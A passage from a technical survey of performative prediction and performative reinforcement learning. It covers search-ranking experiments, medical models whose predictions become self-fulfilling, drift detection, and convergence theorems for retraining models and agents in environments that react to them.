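Moving the first result to third place lowered its click rate by 27 percentage points, so Google's performative power over clicks on that result is at least 0.27. A more drastic rearrangement might have a larger effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe a hypothetical shopping site that gets 80% of its visitors through Google, 70% of those while it ranks first or second. Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic with small changes to the results page.

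In every arrangement tested, the result in first place got the most clicks on average. A search engine that used clicks to evaluate its ranking would therefore confirm almost any of these rankings, which makes them close to performatively stable. Only the experiment could separate relevance from position. It showed that Google's normal ranking did contain real information, because Google's first choice got more clicks in first place than other results did there.

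The volunteers were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so the exact percentages may not hold for other users. The design also assumes that a rearranged page does not affect a person's later searches. That is plausible for occasional swaps that users don't notice, but after a permanent change, users might trust the ranking less or website owners might redesign their pages. An experiment on single searches cannot detect either reaction.

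### Medical models that stay accurate while doing harm

The most detailed results in medicine are still theoretical. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients while its accuracy after deployment stays the same or improves. In the paper's main example, which is hypothetical, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the best outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit from it.

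The following invented numbers show the effect, with equally many patients in each group:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| AUC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Survival among patients with fast-growing tumours has halved. The AUC has risen because the two groups now differ more in survival, which makes survivors easier to tell from those who die. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

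A calibration check would reveal a problem at first, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survive. But if the hospital retrains the model, it correctly predicts 20%. The hospital still withholds treatment, so the next round of data looks the same and the model is performatively stable. A calibration check would then find no error, even though the harm continues.

A helpful model can also look inaccurate. If a model identifies patients at high risk of a heart attack and doctors give them an effective drug, fewer of them have heart attacks and the model looks less accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it has not changed any outcomes. Their theorems assume that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, which is rarely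 true in practice, and that the model adds a single yes-or-no feature. Under these assumptions, a hospital can tell whether the model helped or harmed patients from whether the AUC rose or fell, as long as it knows the earlier treatment policy and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a similar danger with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. In their hypothetical example, a model gives certain transplant patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance is above 10%, so these patients don't receive it and die. After retraining, the model gives such patients a 0% chance. If ECMO later improves, the hospital's records will not show that it could now save them.

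Fybish and Susnjak cite medical research in which self-fulfilling predictions in resuscitation decisions affected survival. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes cases in which acting on the prediction changes the outcome from those in which it changes only how the outcome comes about. A patient whose doctors withdraw treatment because of a prediction might have died anyway, perhaps a little later and from another immediate cause. The hospital's records look the same either way, so nobody can tell from them how many deaths the prediction caused.

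*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes a partial remedy, which is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Developers could also look for patients whom doctors treated even though the model predicted a poor outcome. But doctors may have had good reasons to expect those patients to do better than predicted, so their survival may not show what treatment would do for the others.

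### Separating the model's effect from other changes

After a hospital adopts a model, its death rate can fall because the model helps or because a mild winter brings fewer cases of flu. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without the model.

The most reliable way to measure these effects is to deploy the model at random. The browser extension randomised individual searches, but randomising individual patients in a hospital is harder because the same doctors may treat patients with and without a prediction, and what they learn from one group can affect the other. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore suggest randomising whole hospitals, units or teams. They warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

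Randomisation can also miss effects that appear only when many people use the model. If a navigation service shows its forecast to a random 5% of drivers, those drivers will find the country road clear, but it would fill up if everyone saw the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore treat the result of an experiment on position as a lower bound on performative power only if people do not affect one another.

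When a trial is impossible, an institution can introduce the model in different places at different times. Suppose that between January and June, readmissions fall from 20% to 15% at hospitals that start using the model in January, and from 20% to 18% at hospitals that don't start until July. The model's estimated effect is a reduction of three percentage points, assuming readmissions would otherwise have fallen equally in both groups. This assumption often fails if institutions choose when to start. In Wisconsin, the districts that used the warning system most tended to have below-average graduation rates, so a simple comparison with other districts would have made the system look harmful.

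Both designs usually compare using a model with using none, but the sensitivity ε depends on comparisons between models. To estimate ε, an institution would have to deploy several models, and a pair it had not tried might still produce a larger shift. None of the field studies above measures ε, so they don't show whether the condition for retraining to converge holds in practice.

The detector that Gower-Winter and colleagues proposed in December 2024 swaps a fixed pattern of predictions at intervals. It works on a single stream of data and needs no separate control group. The team ran it 50 times in each setting on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. They set the statistical test to a 1% significance level, but it still produced the false alarms mentioned earlier, in up to 20% of runs without feedback. An institution that relied on a single run could therefore blame its model for a change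 that the model did not cause.

Researchers testing a detector for performative drift knew of no real dataset where such drift had been confirmed, so they added artificial feedback to three existing datasets. In the water-quality and loan data, the detector found all but the weakest feedback almost every time. In the credit-card data, where only 0.17% of transactions belonged to the rarer class, it found none. Many of the cases that matter most, such as fraud and rare diseases, are similarly unbalanced.

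The detector also has to run early. Detection became less reliable when the detector shared the stream with a model that created strong feedback, because the data soon stopped changing. In the hospital example, the harmful model has already reached this stable state after retraining. A standard detector called DDM, which detects rises in the model's errors, failed in every simulated case because the feedback did not increase the errors. ADWIN, which monitors the data for changes, did better than the new detector when feedback was weak, but it cannot identify the cause of a change.

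### When an institution changes the rules

All these methods test for shifts in data, but an institution can also respond to AI by changing its rules. For example, if AI tools help researchers write papers faster and a website that hosts their papers receives more every month, its managers might limit each person to two papers a month.

The AI tools in this example write papers and predict nothing, so this is not strictly performative prediction, but it shows a kind of reaction that a small ε leaves out. Before the limit, a little more use of AI meant somewhat more submissions, which a smooth map could describe. Afterwards, a researcher with three finished papers can post only two, even if the AI tools haven't changed. Nobody could have predicted the limit's date or size from earlier submission figures.

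The effect of such a rule is also hard to measure. Even if submissions kept rising after the limit, they might have risen faster without it. A limit that applies to everyone from the same day leaves no comparison group. If the website introduced it one subject at a time, researchers could compare subjects with and without it.

### How much precaution to take

Fybish and Susnjak propose that institutions choose their precautions by rating a model low, medium or high on two scales. Strength is how much deploying the model changes the data, and impact is how serious the consequences of that change are. They recommend ordinary monitoring when strength is low and impact is low or medium. They consider automatic retraining safe when strength is medium or high but impact is low, as with music recommendations. When impact is high, they recommend that people redesign the model and avoid automatic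 retraining, whatever the strength.

Putting severity first makes sense, because an institution can often judge how bad an effect would be before it can measure its size. The hospital example also supports the advice against automatic retraining in serious cases, because retraining there removes the only visible sign of harm.

The ratings are less reliable. Fybish and Susnjak acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and that people could reasonably place the same model in neighbouring cells. Their written definitions of the three zones also leave out models with medium impact and medium or high strength, such as online shopping recommendations and surge pricing. And they do not always follow their own definition of impact, which counts only harm that comes from a change in the data. By that definition, a hurricane forecast has low impact because it cannot move the hurricane. But they rate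 stock forecasting for shops as medium impact because inaccurate forecasts waste money, which would be true even if the forecasts had no effect on demand.

A low strength rating is also not always reassuring. The Wisconsin system existed to change outcomes, so if its labels had no effect, it failed. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) argue in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* that institutions should judge a model by whether deploying it has the effects they want, compared with what they were doing before. This is a position paper with no measurements of its own, but its standard fits the Wisconsin case better than a strength rating does.

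Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also used the Wisconsin data to compare a model trained on everything known about each student with a simpler one trained only on facts about schools and districts. Of the 11% of students each model ranked as most at risk, 61% graduated on time in the first model's group and 68% in the simpler model's group. Both groups had plenty of room to improve, so help that raised graduation rates by five percentage points would have produced about as many extra graduates in either group. The state could probably have achieved the same result without scoring individual students.

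## What changes when the model is an agent that acts?

The models in the previous sections only make predictions, which a person or institution then acts on. An agent chooses its own actions, and each action affects the situation in which it makes its next choice. Its policy can also change how people behave. If a self-driving car always gives way at crossings, for example, pedestrians may learn to step out in front of it, and the car will then face busier crossings than its developers trained it for. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the theory of performative prediction to such agents.

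Reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, starts from a simple model of the environment. At each step the agent is in a state s, such as "waiting at a crossing", and takes an action a, such as "drive on". The transition probability P(s, a, s′) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent also receives a reward r(s, a), a number that might be high for making progress and low for braking hard. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. (From here on, γ no longer stands for the curvature of the loss.) With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

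A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the transition probabilities P and rewards r are the same for every policy. Mandal and colleagues replace them with an environment map M(π), which gives the transition probabilities P_π and rewards r_π that hold once π is deployed. Like D(θ), the map depends only on what is currently deployed, so the same policy always produces the same environment.

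The two-argument risk of performative prediction has a direct counterpart, the expected total reward of a policy π′ in the environment that a possibly different policy π produces:

V(π, π′) = E[ r_π(s₀, a₀) + γ r_π(s₁, a₁) + γ² r_π(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here π′ chooses the actions, and M(π) determines the rewards and the next states. A policy π is performatively stable if V(π, π) ≥ V(π, π′) for every π′, so retraining in M(π) gives no reason to change π. It is performatively optimal if V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π′) for every π′.

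### An example with one state

Mandal and colleagues show with a very small example that the two can differ. There is one state and there are two actions, a and b. They could describe a radio station that plays either a new song (a) or an old favourite (b). If the station plays new songs a share θ of the time, the rewards are

r(a) = ½ − εθ and r(b) = ½ + εθ

In other words, listeners tire of new songs as they hear more of them, but they enjoy the favourites more for the change. With ε = 0.2, the rewards per song are:

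| Share of new songs (θ) | Reward for a new song | Reward for a favourite | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.500 |

The optimal policy plays new songs a quarter of the time and earns 0.525 per step. It is not stable, because in the station's records favourites earn 0.55 and new songs 0.45. A station that retrains on these records drops the new songs and expects to earn 0.55, but earns 0.50. Playing only favourites is the one stable policy, since the two actions then earn the same and the station has no reason to change.

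This example has essentially no transitions, so it behaves just like performative prediction. The new difficulties begin when a policy changes which states the agent's actions lead to.

### Visit frequencies

Perdomo and colleagues' proof that retraining converges relies on a loss that curves upward in the model's parameters. The total reward of a policy does not have a similarly convenient shape as a function of the action probabilities. Mandal and colleagues therefore describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less:

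d(s, a) = Σₖ γᵏ · Pr(sₖ = s, aₖ = a)

These visit frequencies add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. The total reward is the sum of d(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is linear in d. Dividing d(s, a) by the total for state s recovers the policy.

An agent cannot achieve every list of visit frequencies. It can only be in a state as often as it starts there or arrives from somewhere else:

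Σ_a d(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ · Σ_{s′,a} d(s′, a) · P(s′, a, s)

where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s. This constraint contains the transition probabilities, so when they change, the set of achievable visit frequencies changes too.

Suppose a car starts at a crossing and its goal is to reach the open road, where it then stays. If nobody steps out, it leaves after one step, and its visit frequencies are 1 for the crossing and 9 for the road. After pedestrians learn that the car gives way, it gets through on only half of its attempts, and the best any policy can achieve is 1.8 for the crossing and 8.2 for the road.

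For this reason, one step of the proof for prediction fails for agents. The step compares G(θ) and G(θ′), the best models for two sets of data, and requires both models to be permitted under either set. This holds for a bank, which may deploy the same models whatever its applicants do. For an agent, the visit frequencies that are best in one environment may be impossible in the other, and then we can't conclude anything from the comparison. If only the rewards change, the achievable set stays the same and the problem does not arise.

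Mandal and colleagues avoid this problem by solving the dual problem, which assigns a number to each state instead of choosing visit frequencies directly. These numbers can take any value, so the set of permitted numbers stays the same when the transitions change. They prove that each round of retraining brings the numbers closer to those of a stable policy, and then use this to derive a result about visit frequencies.

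### How much regularisation the theorem requires

The total reward is a straight-line function of d, so even a tiny reaction can make retraining cycle forever, as it did with the straight-line loss earlier. Mandal and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, a step known as regularisation, and in each round solve

maximise Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a) − (λ/2) · Σ d(s, a)²

over the achievable visit frequencies. The penalty is smallest when the agent spreads its visits evenly, and λ sets its weight.

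The theorem also needs the environment to react gradually. If the visit frequencies move by a distance of one, the rewards may move by at most ε_r and the transition probabilities by at most ε_P. A stable occupancy measure then always exists, even without the penalty. Repeated retraining is certain to converge to the stable solution of the penalised problem if

λ > 12 · S^(3/2) · (2ε_r + 5S·ε_P) / (1 − γ)⁴

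where S is the number of states.

Take an environment with 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards that do not react at all, and a transition sensitivity ε_P of 0.001. Two lists of visit frequencies can be at most about 14 apart, so the entire table of transition probabilities never moves by more than 0.014. Even so, the weight must exceed

12 × 31.6 × 0.05 / 0.0001 ≈ 190,000

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 10 in total. With two actions per state, the penalty is at least 470,000 for every policy. The solution is then almost exactly the one with the most even visits. In a given environment, rewards can move the visit frequencies a distance of at most 0.00003 from those that minimize the penalty.

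Mandal and colleagues also bound how far the resulting policy can be from stable when measured by reward without the penalty. In the example, the bound is 9.5 million, while the maximum total reward is 10. The bound would fall to 1 only if the transition sensitivity were about one ten-billionth.

Such figures may be due more to the proof than to the problem. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) studies environments that a limited number of features can describe, however many states there are. Applying its theorem to the original setting reduces the required weight by a factor of S^(3/2)/(1 − γ)³, which is about 32,000 in the example, and leaves a weight of about 6, ignoring constant factors. The penalty would still be at least 15 for every policy, so it would still compete with the rewards. The newer theorem also holds only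 if the transition sensitivity is below a limit, whatever the weight. With the constants that Mandal and Radanović use for this case, the limit in the example is about 0.00009, so the theorem would not cover a sensitivity of 0.001.

### Experiments on a grid

Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a simulated grid world, where a leader and several followers jointly steer a character from a start square to a goal. The leader picks a direction at each step, and the followers can override it by majority. Ordinary squares carry a penalty of 0.01, slightly worse ones 0.02 and dangerous ones 0.5, and a follower receives a penalty of 0.05 for each intervention. Each follower evaluates the leader's policy on its own slightly altered map of the grid. The leader retrains repeatedly, and for the leader, the followers are part of an environment that reacts to its policy.

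The followers choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward they expect from it and β determines how abruptly they react. If there were only two options and Q was higher by 0.1 for one of them, followers would choose that one 73% of the time with β = 10 and practically always with β = 200.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and 1,000 rounds of retraining, the results were:

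| Method | Setting varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining, λ = 1 | β | Failed to settle when the followers reacted abruptly, for example at β = 200 |
| Full retraining, β = 10 | λ | Settled only if λ was large enough, and faster as λ increased |
| Small gradient steps | Step size | Settled for steps up to about 1/λ, fastest near 1/λ, and diverged for large steps |
| Retraining on samples | Number of trajectories per round | Came closer to the stable policy with more data |

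These results agree with the theory about which changes help. They also suggest that the theorem requires far more regularisation than necessary, since retraining settled at λ = 1 when the followers reacted smoothly enough. In the ten-state example, the theorem guarantees convergence at that weight only for a transition sensitivity below about 0.000000005. But the experiment used a single small grid and simulated followers who reacted according to a smooth formula.

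An agent learning from samples sees only the states that its current policy visits, a problem that a bank has to a lesser degree. If the agent never enters a side street, it learns nothing about side streets, even if they have become the best route. For sampled data, Mandal and colleagues therefore assume that each deployed policy at least occasionally does everything that the best policy for the resulting environment would do. In the grid, they compared two ways of using the samples. One estimated the rewards and transitions, then solved the penalised problem as if the estimates were exact. The other solved a version of the problem written directly in terms of the samples, and gave better results with 500 or 1,000 trajectories per round.

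The followers' reactions are known in such a simulation, but calculating a useful sensitivity is still hard. Mandal and Radanović derive a bound for a leader and one follower who responds by the same exponential rule. If both agents have two actions, β is 1, rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the bound allows a transition probability to change by up to 1,600 times the change in the leader's policy. This is almost useless, because no probability can change by more than 1. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of followers.

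### Searching for the optimal policy

All of this work aims at a stable policy, which can be worse than the optimal one, as in the radio station example. Chen and Huang (2025) look for the optimal policy directly in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*. Their method resembles the derivative-free methods for prediction, which estimate a slope by deploying slightly altered models.

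Suppose the station plays new songs 10% of the time. Its records show a reward of 0.48 for new songs and 0.52 for favourites, so retraining would remove the new songs. But if the station tries other shares, it earns an average of 0.5148 per song at 9% and 0.5172 at 11%, so it should play more new songs. The trial results include the listeners' reaction to the change, which retraining ignores.

With many states, the agent repeats the following steps:

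1. Draw a random direction u in which to change the policy, such that the action probabilities in each state still add up to one.
2. Deploy π + δu and π − δu, where δ is a small number, and measure the total reward of each.
3. Repeat this for N directions and estimate the gradient as

   ĝ = (S(A − 1) / 2Nδ) · Σᵢ [ V(π + δuᵢ, π + δuᵢ) − V(π − δuᵢ, π − δuᵢ) ] · uᵢ

   where A is the number of actions.
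4. In each state, move some probability towards the action with the highest entry in ĝ, while keeping every action's probability above a fixed minimum.

Without the minimum, the trial changes could produce negative probabilities. Chen and Huang also replace the penalty on visit frequencies with an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for choosing its actions less predictably. The method therefore looks for the policy that is optimal with the bonus included.

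Chen and Huang prove that their method reaches the optimum, not just a local peak, if the bonus is strong enough to outweigh the environment's reaction, because every point where the slope is zero is then optimal. They also assume that the environment reacts smoothly to the policy and that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency.

This condition is again very strict. For ten states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, no weight satisfies their formula unless the transition sensitivity is below about 0.000002. Chen and Huang measure sensitivity per unit of change in the action probabilities, so this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones. A heavier weight does not always help, because the term for the environment's reaction also grows with the weight.

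The method also needs many deployments. To get within Δ of the highest total, it has to evaluate on the order of 1/Δ⁴ policies, ignoring a logarithmic factor. That is 10,000 policies for Δ = 0.1 and 100 million for Δ = 0.01, before constant factors. Each evaluation requires deploying a policy and giving the environment time to react. In a simulation with a bonus weight of 0.5, Chen and Huang found that their method earned more than repeated retraining, whether or not they counted the bonus. The method is therefore attractive when a good simulator of the reaction exists, but few operators could try thousands of policies on real pedestrians.

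### Local and global stability

In prediction, Farina and Perdomo removed the need for a sensitivity condition by allowing a random mixture of models. In 2026, Mandal examined whether the same works for agents. The agent draws a policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end, and the environment reacts to the policy that was drawn. A mixture is globally stable, up to a gap δ, if

average of V(π, π′) ≤ average of V(π, π) + δ for every π′

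where the averages run over the policies π in the mixture. This is the counterpart of a δ-stable mixture of models, with total reward in place of loss.

Local stability compares decisions one at a time. Let Q_π(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, in the environment M(π). At state s, the gain from deciding as π′ would, instead of as π does, is

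gain(s) = Σ_a [ π′(a|s) − π(a|s) ] · Q_π(s, a)

A mixture is locally stable if no π′ has a positive average gain when each state is weighted by how often the *deployed* policy visits it. By a standard identity, global stability is the same condition with each state weighted by how often the *alternative* policy π′ would visit it. For a single policy, local stability means that no small change to the policy increases the reward to first order while the environment stays fixed.

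Mandal proves that an agent can always reach local stability approximately, even if the environment jumps abruptly in response to the policy. The agent begins by choosing every action with equal probability. After deployment number t, it updates the policy as follows:

πₜ₊₁(a|s) ∝ πₜ(a|s) · exp(η · wₜ(s) · Qₜ(s, a))

Here wₜ(s) is the share of its discounted time that the agent spent in s, Qₜ is the function Q for the policy it has just deployed, and η is a step size. Actions with higher returns become more likely, and the probabilities change fastest in the states that the agent visits most. After T deployments, an equal mixture of all the policies has a local gap of at most

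(1/(1 − γ)²) · √(S ln A / 2T)

The bound falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of deployments. With ten states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound reaches 1, a tenth of the highest possible total reward, after about 35,000 deployments.

The proof treats each state as a separate online-learning problem. The update is Hedge, a no-regret algorithm, so its regret guarantee holds in each state for any sequence of returns. The weights wₜ(s) come from the agent's own behaviour, and the update already includes them.

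A sample-based version needs a number of trajectories proportional to 1/δ² for a gap of δ. But it assumes that after each deployment, the agent can restart in chosen states and try every action there. This is possible in a simulator, but a car on a public road can't restart in the middle of a near-collision. The theory also assumes that people react to the policy in use during an episode. If pedestrians respond to a car's average behaviour over several months, the results do not apply.

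### The survival chain

A locally stable mixture can still be far from globally stable. Mandal shows this with an example called the survival chain, which the AI model Fable 5 generated. In story form, a courier walks along several streets in a row and chooses the left or right pavement in each. Robbers who know the courier's policy wait on the same side of every street, picking the side that gives the policy the lower chance of getting through. A courier who gets past the last street earns 1 at every later step, and one who meets the robbers may fail and earn nothing.

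Suppose there are two streets and the robbers always catch a courier who walks on their side. In half of the episodes, the courier goes left with a probability of 51% in each street, so the robbers wait on the left. In the other half, the probability is 49% and they wait on the right. The courier gets past each street 49% of the time. The following changes leave the robbers where they are:

| Courier's behaviour | Chance of getting through |
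|---|---|
| As in the mixture | 24.0% |
| Always left in the first street only | 24.5% |
| Always left in the second street only | 24.5% |
| Always left in both streets | 50% |

Changing a single decision hardly helps, and the gain from doing so, the local gap, shrinks towards zero as 51% and 49% approach 50%. But changing both decisions together doubles the chance of success.

No other mixture solves the problem. Since the robbers pick the worse side for each policy, the courier never gets through more than 25% of the time. Wherever the robbers wait, exactly one of the two simple policies "always left" and "always right" succeeds, so averaged over all episodes, at least one of them succeeds at least 50% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, getting through is worth 8.1, so every mixture has a global gap of at least 2.0. With ten streets, the courier would get through at most once in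 a thousand episodes, while one of the simple policies would still succeed at least half the time.

### Why changing transitions cause the trouble

Going left in the second street gains almost nothing on average over all episodes, because the robbers wait on each side half the time. But a courier who always goes left reaches the second street only when the robbers are on the right, so going left again is correct. The average does not show this gain because it includes episodes in which that courier would already have failed.

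Suppose instead that the robbers can only take some money and cannot stop the courier. The rewards still depend on the courier's policy as abruptly as before, but the transitions are fixed. A courier who always goes left walks along both streets in every episode, so the total gain is the discounted sum of the gains in the two streets. If both gains are close to zero on average, so is the total.

The same argument applies in general. When the transitions are fixed, an alternative policy visits a given state with the same frequency in every environment that the mixture produces. Hedge keeps the average gain in each state small, so the sum of these gains, weighted by the fixed visit frequencies, is also small. When the transitions react, the weights vary between environments and can be largest where the alternative policy does well. With only one street, the local and global gaps are equal because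 no earlier decision can affect who arrives.

### A limit on how far transitions can move

Global stability therefore needs some restriction on the transitions. Mandal's condition, the bounded transition range, uses a fixed reference table of transition probabilities. Under every deployed policy, the actual probabilities for each state and action must differ from the reference by at most ε_P in total. They can change abruptly within this range, so the condition is weaker than the sensitivity condition of 2023. It places no restriction on how the rewards react to the deployed policy.

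Under this condition, Mandal uses Hedge without the weights wₜ(s) and proves that the global gap is at most

(1/(1 − γ)²) · √(ln A / 2T) + γε_P/(1 − γ)³

The first term shrinks to zero as the number of deployments grows, but the second does not. The second term comes from the difference between the alternative policy's visits under the reference table and its visits in the actual environments. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a maximum total reward of 10, the second term is 0.9 when ε_P = 0.001, so the guarantee is of some use. When ε_P = 0.01, the term is 9 and the guarantee is almost useless.

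Mandal also proves that part of this gap is unavoidable if the agent learns only from trajectories of the policies it deploys. In the environment for this proof, the agent makes one choice among K actions, where K is at least 20. All but one of them succeed half the time. The remaining action is slightly better than the others if the policy chooses it less than half the time, and slightly worse otherwise. The agent doesn't know which action this is. If it has seen at most K/(24ε_P²) trajectories in total, then for at least one choice of the hidden action, its expected global gap is at least

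γε_P / (8(1 − γ))

For a discount factor of 0.9 and ε_P = 0.001, this is about 0.001, roughly 800 times smaller than the 0.9 in the guarantee. The true limit could be anywhere between these two values.

The lower bound also depends on the cap on trajectories, which is about 830,000 in this case if K is 20. An agent with enough data to identify the hidden action could close the gap almost completely by choosing that action exactly half the time in half of its deployments and slightly less than half the time in the others. In the survival chain, every mixture has a gap, however much data the agent has. This gap shrinks with the square of ε_P when ε_P is small. For ε_P = 0.001 and a chain of 20 streets, it is about 0.00006.

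## What if the environment remembers earlier versions, or several learners deploy at once?

Most of the results so far assume that the environment reacts immediately and fully to the latest model, and that only one learner is retraining. Neither assumption fits an agent released among people. Pedestrians may need months to learn how a self-driving car behaves, and by then several companies' cars may share the road. An early measurement can miss most of the reaction when the environment is still responding to earlier versions. Retraining can also fail to settle when several learners share an environment, even if each would settle on its own.

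### A reaction that takes time

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, Tr. The next distribution depends on the current one as well as on the deployed model:

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ)

In one of their examples, the population covers a fixed share δ of the remaining distance to D(θ) in each period:

dₜ = (1 − δ) · dₜ₋₁ + δ · D(θₜ)

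Suppose δ is 20%. The miniature bank, with μ = ε = 0.2, stops treating everyone alike, deploys the stable model θ = 0.25 and keeps it. Without memory, the default rate of weak applicants would jump from 70% to 75%. With memory it creeps up:

| Periods since deployment | Share of the reaction that has happened | Default rate, weak applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 36% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 67% | 73.4% |
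| 10 | 89% | 74.5% |
| 20 | 99% | 74.9% |

After n periods the share is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. A bank that tests after one period would estimate the sensitivity at 0.04 instead of 0.2.

If the bank knew that the reaction had this shape, it could extrapolate the total rise from the first two periods. The rate rises by 1 point in the first period and 0.8 in the second, so each rise is 80% of the last, and the rises add up to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 points. In practice, these rises are hard to detect, because with 1,000 weak applicants per period, chance alone typically moves the observed rate by about 1.4 points.

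In another example from Brown and colleagues, groups in the population learn about a new model at different times. If one group hears of it a year after the others, nobody can tell from the first year's data how that group will react.

### Retraining a model when people remember

With memory, retraining has to settle on a stable pair, which consists of a model and a distribution. The model is the best fit to the distribution, and the distribution no longer changes while the model stays in use. Brown and colleagues assume that

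W(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ ε · W(d, d′) + ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

so ε now limits the response to the population's own past as well as to the model. They prove that retraining converges to a single stable pair if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

γ is again the curvature of the loss, and β its smoothness. Without memory, ε only had to be below γ/β. In their example of why the stricter condition matters, the next outcome is 1 + ε · (previous outcome) + ε · θ and the loss is the squared error, so β = γ. Retraining sets θ to the previous outcome, so each change in the model is 2ε times the one before. The model settles at 5 when ε = 0.4, but when ε = 0.6, it goes through 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 and keeps growing, though it would settle without memory.

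The condition is stricter than it needs to be for slow populations. Since β is never smaller than γ here, ε must be below one half, but the population in the 20% example carries over 80% of its previous state. The difficulty comes from using one constant for two effects. Let a be the sensitivity to the previous distribution and b the sensitivity to the model. Retraining moves the model by at most β/γ times the shift in the data, so the same argument gives convergence whenever

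a + bβ/γ < 1

In the 20% example, a is 0.8 and b is 0.2 times the sensitivity of D(θ). The condition then reduces to the one for a population without memory, so this kind of memory slows convergence but doesn't prevent it. In the miniature bank, each round multiplies the error by 0.84 instead of 0.2, so reducing the error a hundredfold takes 27 rounds instead of three.

Memory can help forecasts settle even when people act against them. In the earlier road example, forecasts alternated between 30% and 70% forever. If traffic instead moves only a fifth of the way toward its full response each evening, forecasts that start at 30% go to 38%, 42.8% and 45.7%, and approach 50%.

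The bank could also wait until the population has almost stopped changing before it retrains. If it waits 21 periods each time, three retrainings achieve the hundredfold reduction, but they take 63 periods. Brown and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulation with the credit records described earlier, in which one group reacted to the current model, another to the previous one and a third to the one before that. Immediate retraining settled sooner in every setting they tried, while delayed retraining needed fewer retrainings unless the reaction was very strong. The slower groups were at a disadvantage under both methods. Over the first ten periods at the middle reaction strength, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest with immediate retraining, and 2.09% more with delayed retraining.

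### When the environment also changes by itself

A stable pair stays fixed only if nothing else changes. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study data that come partly from people's reaction to the model and partly from a source that drifts for other reasons. If a recession raises μ in the miniature bank from 0.2 to 0.24, the stable model moves from 0.25 to 0.30. Lee and Zrnic therefore compare the learner with a moving sequence of stable or optimal models.

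Farina and Perdomo drop all assumptions about how the data depend on past models. They prove that a no-regret algorithm still produces a stable sequence of models, meaning that in the long run its average loss is no higher than that of any fixed model on the same data. This guarantee is limited because deploying a fixed model would have led to different data. The result also does not describe what would happen if the learner stopped and kept one of its models.

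### Agents in gradually shifting environments

Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, add memory to the environment map of the previous section. The rewards and transition probabilities in each round depend on the deployed policy and on their own previous values. One constant, ι, limits the response to the policy, and another, ε, limits the dependence on the previous environment. If ε is below one and the operator keeps the same policy, the environment settles. They compare three schemes:

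| Scheme | When the policy changes | Data for the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated retraining | Every round | The latest round |
| Delayed retraining | Every k rounds | The last of the k rounds |
| Mixed delayed retraining | Every k rounds | All k rounds, with more from later ones |

The mixed scheme takes v times as many samples from each round as from the round before. With k = 3 and v = 1.1, the three rounds supply 30%, 33% and 37% of the data. Older samples are less reliable because the environment was further from settling when they were collected. Each step back can increase this error by a factor of 1/ε, while the number of samples falls by a factor of v. The theorem requires v to be greater than 1/ε, so that the number of samples falls faster than the error can grow. With ε = 0.8, v must be above 1.25. If the operator also waits many rounds between updates, the last round needs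 to supply only a little over a fifth of the data. This helps when each round yields few samples, as with a small fleet of cars.

The theorems also suggest that delaying retraining helps when the environment has a long memory but barely responds to the policy. The penalty weight λ that delayed retraining requires is proportional to ι, so it shrinks as the response weakens. But λ is very large even at ι = 0.001. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.8, the formula for exactly known environments gives about 16,000 before constant factors, while the highest possible total reward is 10.

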